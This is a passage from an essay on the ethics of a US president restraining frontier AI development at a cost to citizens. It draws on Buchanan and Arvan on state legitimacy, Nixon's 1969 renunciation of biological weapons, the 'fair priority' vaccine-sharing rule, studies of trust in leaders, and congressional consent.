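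A few limits would require citizens to give up a great deal. For example, a president might halt all American work on frontier AI to remove a small risk to the world, even though he expected China to use the time to build systems that could let it dictate terms to the United States.

How much citizens lose from a policy also depends on how bad they think a catastrophe would be. In the model, with W at 1, holding back alone benefits Americans if C is above 4.8. If C is 4.5, they lose 0.015, on a scale where coming second is a loss of 1. If C is 1, they lose 0.19. So two senators could agree about what a president owes foreigners and still disagree about whether he was asking Americans for a sacrifice.

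### Does a state exist only for its members?

Debates about sending soldiers to stop a massacre abroad are usually about whether a government has the right to cross the border. In "The Internal Legitimacy of Humanitarian Intervention" (1999), the American philosopher Allen Buchanan asked how the government could justify the mission to its own citizens, who supply the money and the soldiers. A president who slowed AI down for foreigners' benefit would have to answer the same question.

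Buchanan's target was the view that the state is "a discretionary association for the mutual advantage of its members". On this view a country resembles a farmers' cooperative. The farmers set it up for their own benefit, and a manager who gave the harvest to strangers would be betraying them. Arvan (2009), in *In Defense of Discretionary Association Theories of Political Legitimacy*, sets out Buchanan's argument roughly as follows before criticising it:

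1. If the state is only an association of this kind, it must aim only at its own citizens' interests.
2. Morality sometimes requires states to intervene abroad to protect people, for example from genocide.
3. A state that does this is aiming at the interests of people who are not its citizens.
4. So the state is more than an association for its members' advantage.

Buchanan considered two versions of the view he opposed. In the simpler one, a government must always do what is best for its citizens. In the democratic one, it must do what they vote for, which could include rescuing foreigners. He objected that under both versions, there would be nothing wrong with a world in which every state always refused to rescue foreigners.

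He himself believed that a state may also serve justice for people outside it. He thought each of us has a limited duty to help ensure that everyone lives under institutions that protect their basic rights. One person can do little about this alone, but a government can do a lot. Officials who spend some of the nation's resources on it are helping citizens fulfill a duty they already had, not robbing them.

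A convinced nationalist could reject the second step by saying that rescuing foreigners is admirable but never required. Buchanan mostly assumes that it is sometimes required, and Arvan agrees. Few people would defend a government that could have stopped a genocide with little sacrifice but chose not to.

Arvan disputes the first step instead. He argues that John Locke and John Rawls, whom Buchanan named as holding the association view, never said that a state must serve only its members. Locke thought everyone had a duty to help preserve mankind, and that a starving person had a right to what others could spare. People still have these duties after they form a state. Rawls thought a state had to be justifiable to outsiders as well as to its own members, which meant promoting basic human rights everywhere. Arvan adds that citizens can still demand more from their state than foreigners can.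 The woman in Nairobi, for example, may demand that the United States not endanger her, but not that it give her a pension.

None of these philosophers discussed AI, so the following table extends their views.

| What the state is for | Restraint that benefits citizens | Restraint at a small cost to them | Restraint at a large cost to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only its citizens' interests | Required | Forbidden | Forbidden |
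| Whatever its citizens vote for | Permitted if they want it | Permitted if they want it | Permitted if they want it |
| Its citizens and justice for others (Buchanan) | Required in most cases | Permitted, sometimes required | Not required, since the duty is limited |
| Its citizens, within limits set by everyone's basic rights (Locke and Rawls, as Arvan reads them) | Required in most cases | Permitted, sometimes required | Unclear, since neither gives a maximum cost |

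Hamilton's distinction implies that "forbidden" in the top row applies only to gifts, not to what justice requires. In the hacking-model example, delaying the release looks more like a matter of justice, while paying for repairs to Kenya's hospitals would be a gift.

Buchanan and Arvan therefore disagree more about theory than about what a president may do. Both would let a president accept a small loss to the country to protect people abroad, but neither says how large that loss may be.

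### Nixon gives up germ weapons

On 25 November 1969, the United States gave up a whole class of weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, Nixon (1969) said that germ warfare had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause worldwide epidemics and harm future generations. Many people now worry about advanced AI for much the same reasons.

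Richard Nixon had reached the decision through a formal review. His defence secretary, Melvin Laird, had asked for it that spring, according to the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. Nixon said it was the first thorough review of the subject at the presidential level. The National Security Council had treated the subject as taboo when he was vice president in the 1950s, and he thought ignorance usually caused more fear than knowledge did.

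The United States had been developing biological weapons since the Second World War and had stockpiled them. Nixon limited future work to defence, such as immunisation and controlling the spread of disease, and told the Defense Department to recommend how to dispose of the stockpile. The army destroyed it over the next few years.

Nixon gave up a real military option, but the sacrifice was not very painful. The United States still had thousands of nuclear weapons to answer a germ attack. Germs were also awkward weapons, because they act slowly and a change in the wind can carry them back to the army that released them. Since an epidemic could reach America, Nixon was protecting his own citizens as well as everyone else.

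Nixon was less willing to give up weapons he considered more useful. His formal order, *United States Policy on Chemical Warfare Program and Bacteriological/Biological Research Program*, renounced the first use of chemical weapons but kept the ability to retaliate with them. The renunciation did not cover tear gas or herbicides, which American forces were using in Vietnam. Because Nixon avoided a large loss to his country, his decision can't show that a leader may accept one for the world's sake.

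Nixon also backed a British draft treaty against biological weapons, which until then had only Canada's support. The Soviet Union had wanted a single treaty on chemical and biological weapons, but in 1971 it agreed to deal with biological weapons separately. Countries began signing the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in 1975. It bans developing, making and stockpiling these weapons but provides no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

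The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its own programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth in 1992.

The United States gave up its biological weapons, and the Soviet Union built more. Supporters of racing can reasonably cite this as a warning about unilateral restraint. But the decision does not seem to have made Americans less safe, since nuclear weapons could deter a Soviet attack just as well as biological weapons could. Keeping the biological weapons would not have protected anyone from a leak in Sverdlovsk either.

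Nixon gave up biological weapons, which the United States could do without because it had nuclear weapons. A president who gave up a lead in AI could not rely on that substitute if Aschenbrenner is right that superintelligence could defeat nuclear forces. A president today would need to know whether the country could do without a larger AI lead before giving it up.

The convention is a better warning about promises that nobody can check. It was supposed to make restraint mutual, but it restrained only the governments that meant to obey it. Inspections might also have reassured the Soviet side. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet programme, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon and thought the Americans were continuing in secret. So a country that really has stopped may need inspections as much as its rival does, because it can't otherwise convince the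 rival that it has stopped.

A limit on frontier AI could be easier to verify than a ban on biological weapons, because the largest data centres are hard to hide, while a germ laboratory can look like a vaccine factory. But inspectors would still have to find out what the computers were doing.

### A rule for sharing scarce vaccines

Buchanan later helped work out how far a government may favour its own people when lives are at stake abroad. In *On the Ethics of Vaccine Nationalism* (2021), he and eleven other scholars, led by the American bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, considered how many Covid vaccines a rich country could keep. They rejected both the extreme nationalist view that it could vaccinate everyone at home before sending any doses abroad and the extreme cosmopolitan view that it had to ignore borders.

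They called their own rule "fair priority for residents". A government may keep vaccines for its residents only as far as it needs them to hold deaths at "a noncrisis level", and it must share the rest. It must also take reasonable precautions such as masks and better ventilation.

*Sobre la ética del nacionalismo de las vacunas* (2023), the Spanish translation of a paper by Emanuel, Buchanan and colleagues, sets the level by comparison with a bad flu season, the American winter of 2017–18, when flu killed about 60,000 people. That is about 165 deaths a day over a year, 0.2 deaths per thousand people, and 2% of all deaths. In Carnegie Council's *The Ethics of Global Vaccine Distribution, Part Four, with Ezekiel J. Emanuel* (2021), Emanuel puts a "not-bad" season at 36,000 to 60,000 deaths.

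In January 2021, Covid was killing about 3,000 Americans a day, so the rule would have let the United States keep its vaccines. Once deaths fell to flu-like levels, the country would have had to start sending doses to countries such as Peru, where Covid had killed almost 200,000 of 32.5 million people by mid-July.

The flu comparison relies on a level of risk that Americans had already shown they would live with. They don't close schools or restrict travel for a bad flu season, so they can hardly call the same number of Covid deaths an emergency when Peruvians ask for vaccines. Emanuel and colleagues wanted a standard that ordinary people could understand, a government could justify to the people expected to follow it, and officials could use in a crisis with poor data. A more exact standard would have started arguments that couldn't be settled before the pandemic ended.

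The rule still lets governments favour their own people. Cécile Fabre, who co-wrote the paper, said in Carnegie Council's *The Ethics of Global Vaccine Distribution, Part One, with Cécile Fabre* (2021) that the more plausible kind of nationalism rests on shared residence rather than race. Living under the same state could oblige people to put one another first. But under the rule, this priority covers survival and not comfort. Residents' interest in no longer wearing masks in shops can't outweigh a stranger's interest in staying alive.

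Rich countries could object that they had paid for the vaccine research. Emanuel and colleagues reply that those countries already get the profits and early access, and that the work depended on people and materials from all over the world, such as the compound from a Chilean tree used in several possible vaccines. They also think that wealth shouldn't decide who gets something that saves lives, just as a hospital shouldn't give a scarce liver to the patient who donates the most money.

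People around the world wrote the text that AI models learned from, and factories in Taiwan make many of the chips. An American politician might still say that AI is purely America's property because American companies paid for it, and that foreigners have no claim to be considered. The foreign contributions make this harder to argue, though they don't give a country like Kenya ownership of American AI.

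In *Allocating a COVID-19 Vaccine*, Reidar Lie and Franklin Miller took a middle position without an exact threshold. They also accepted that governments may put residents first, but condemned "unbridled vaccine nationalism" that made no properly funded effort to help other countries. Emanuel and colleagues objected that this left unclear how much priority for residents was too much. They were right that a leader with no number to meet can always say he isn't ready to share.

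Even though the rule gave a number, few governments shared as early as it required. Many rich countries later offered third doses to their whole populations while poorer ones waited for first doses. Emanuel thought the case for giving every adult a booster was weaker than the case for giving people their first dose. The same reasoning could apply to an AI lead, because the first few months of lead might protect a country from attack while the next few might add only prestige.

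### How much AI advantage is enough?

Nobody has proposed a similar threshold for AI, and one would be much harder to set. Someone would have to decide how much danger from foreign AI citizens could reasonably be expected to live with. Americans have lived for decades with Russian and Chinese nuclear missiles that could kill most of them, and they haven't tried to conquer either country to remove the danger. One possible rule is that a president may put America's lead first until Chinese AI threatens Americans no more than Chinese missiles already do. After that, the president would have to use any further lead to make AI safer for everyone, for instance by testing it for longer.

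Some people will think this threshold is far too high, because we shouldn't be content with the nuclear danger. Emanuel and his colleagues faced a similar objection, and conceded that countries perhaps should do more about flu. But they argued that a government can't call a danger intolerable if it accepts an equal one every year.

Officials would also need indirect measures of the danger, because they cannot count how close a country is to foreign domination the way they count daily deaths. They could run exercises in which experts attack American power stations with the best Chinese models they can obtain, and record how often the defenders win. They could also estimate China's computing power and how many months its models trail American ones. These measurements would give officials little information about the risk of a sudden leap by a self-improving system, which supporters of racing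 fear most.

The vaccine rule assumed that a country was already taking reasonable precautions. A government that refused to recommend masks couldn't keep extra vaccines to make up for it. Likewise, a government that neglected known weaknesses in its power grid would have a weak case for needing a two-year lead to protect the grid.

The largest difference between sharing vaccines and giving up part of an AI lead is that the second strengthens a rival's relative position. Sending a dose to Peru doesn't make an American sick, and may protect her by slowing the spread of new variants. A country that gave up too much of its AI lead might also never recover it, whereas a government that had shared too many vaccines could keep the next batch. A threshold for AI would therefore need a margin of safety, and every government would be tempted to make that margin very large.

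No such margin would justify endangering foreigners, because the vaccine rule only covers when a government must help them. The extra one-in-twenty risk from racing in the model also equals the risk from 250 bad flu seasons that each kill 0.2 people per thousand.

Emanuel and colleagues hoped that rich countries would adopt their rule in a binding treaty, so that no country would lose out by following it while others hoarded doses. A treaty would also give a president an answer for voters who wanted to keep the doses at home. An AI threshold would need a binding treaty even more, because the country most likely to exploit American restraint would be the rival America feared.

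### Do people trust leaders who help foreigners?

A leader may expect voters to despise him if he gives up something of theirs to help foreigners. *Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis* (2021), by Jim Everett and colleagues, suggests he would sometimes be wrong. They ran online experiments during the pandemic with 23,929 people in 22 countries on six continents. Participants considered leaders who had taken different sides in moral dilemmas about Covid. Some dilemmas were about impartial beneficence, or caring equally about everyone's welfare. For example, a leader might have to choose between keeping medicine for his own citizens and sending it wherever it would do the most good. Others were about instrumental harm, or harming some people to save more.

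The researchers asked 17,591 people how far they trusted the leaders, and gave 12,638 people a task that tested trust through their behaviour. Some people did both. With both methods, people put more trust in leaders who endorsed impartial beneficence and less in leaders who endorsed instrumental harm. Michigan State University, where one of the researchers works, summarised the first result by saying that people trust national leaders more when they try to save the most lives worldwide and don't favour their own citizens.

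This large study is useful evidence against the claim that no politician could survive being fair to foreigners, but it is weak evidence about what voters would accept when their security is at stake. Slowing down AI might help China threaten the country that slows down, while sending medicine to a poor country doesn't help it threaten the sender. A study of a pandemic can't show whether people would still trust a leader who was impartial between their own country and its main military rival.

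People may also admire generosity in a leader but resist making sacrifices for it. *On the Ethics of Vaccine Nationalism* cites an April 2021 article in STAT, a health news site, which reported that most Americans wanted to be vaccinated before the country donated doses. People can hold this preference and still trust a leader who would send their doses abroad, but they may vote for one who wouldn't.

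The result on instrumental harm applies only loosely as an objection to racing. A president who races endangers some people to protect others, but he doesn't use foreigners' deaths as a means to anything. The result may also be less general than it looks. *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, which revisits earlier experiments by Everett and others, argues that people don't always place more trust in someone who refuses to sacrifice one person to save several.

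Even perfect evidence about trust would show only what voters would accept from a leader. It would not show whether the leader's decision was right, because voters can trust a leader who is making a terrible mistake or distrust one who is right.

### How citizens can agree to a sacrifice

The law of trusts is a useful guide to consent. A trustee may not give the family's money to a stranger, however deserving, but an adult beneficiary who understands what is happening can agree to give up her own share, though not her little brother's. Similarly, the disagreement over whether a president should follow citizens' wishes as a delegate or use his own judgment as a trustee matters less when he wants them to sacrifice for someone else's safety, because he should ask them either way.

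The more citizens would give up, the more clearly they should have to agree. A president who signs a pact that makes his own citizens safer is doing his ordinary job and needs only the approval that the constitution requires. If he wants to delay a model for three months to protect foreign hospitals, approval by Congress after a public hearing would probably be enough, since Congress already spends Americans' money on foreign aid. A large sacrifice would need much more than the support of a narrow majority after little discussion. No vote could authorise a president to let another country rule the United States, because later generations would lose their vote.

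Elections are the most familiar way for citizens to agree to limits on AI. A candidate who promised to accept limits, explained what the country would give up, and won would have a much better claim to act than a president who had promised to win the race and then changed his mind. Still, people vote for a candidate for many reasons. Sanders can call on the new Democratic majority to pause AI, but his side's win in the midterm elections doesn't show that voters wanted a pause.

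In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must agree before a treaty can be ratified, so a treaty usually needs support from both parties. This makes it harder for one president to give up the country's advantage on a whim. Nixon could renounce biological weapons by himself, but he asked the Senate to approve the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. The Senate did not approve it until December 1974, partly because of a dispute about tear gas and herbicides.

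Five years would be far too long for AI. Congress could save time by voting in advance on how much a president may offer China, as it has set objectives for trade negotiations. It could, for example, let him accept a one-year halt to training larger models if inspectors could verify that China had stopped too, and require him to seek its approval for anything more. The negotiations with authoritarian powers that Amodei wants would be more credible if American diplomats could show that Congress already supported their offer.

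China's leaders can't get this kind of authorisation. The national legislature can ratify a treaty, but it doesn't oppose the Communist Party leadership, so its approval is little evidence of what citizens want. If Xi gave up some of China's advantage, he would have to defend the decision by showing that Chinese citizens gained too, or by appealing to a duty to others of the kind Buchanan described.

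Open debate matters because citizens can agree to a sacrifice only if they know about it. A president would have to tell them what the country would lose, who would bear the loss, and what the country would gain. If the loss fell mainly on one group, such as workers at AI companies, other citizens could decide whether to compensate them. The president could keep some technical details secret, such as weaknesses that a model had found in the power grid, but not the terms of the bargain.

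It would be hard to blame Kennedy for secretly promising to remove the missiles from Turkey in the middle of a crisis, but Americans had no chance to authorise the promise. Nixon did better in 1969, when he announced his decision to renounce biological weapons from the White House on the day he told congressional leaders. The public had to wait much longer to see the internal documents. The National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, published a collection of them in 2001.

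A president might restrain AI in secret because he feared that voters would object or investors would panic. He would then have trouble claiming that he was acting for the citizens, since he had made sure they couldn't stop him. The sacrifice would also achieve less, because Chinese officials might not believe that the United States had slowed down, and the next president could speed up again without anyone noticing.
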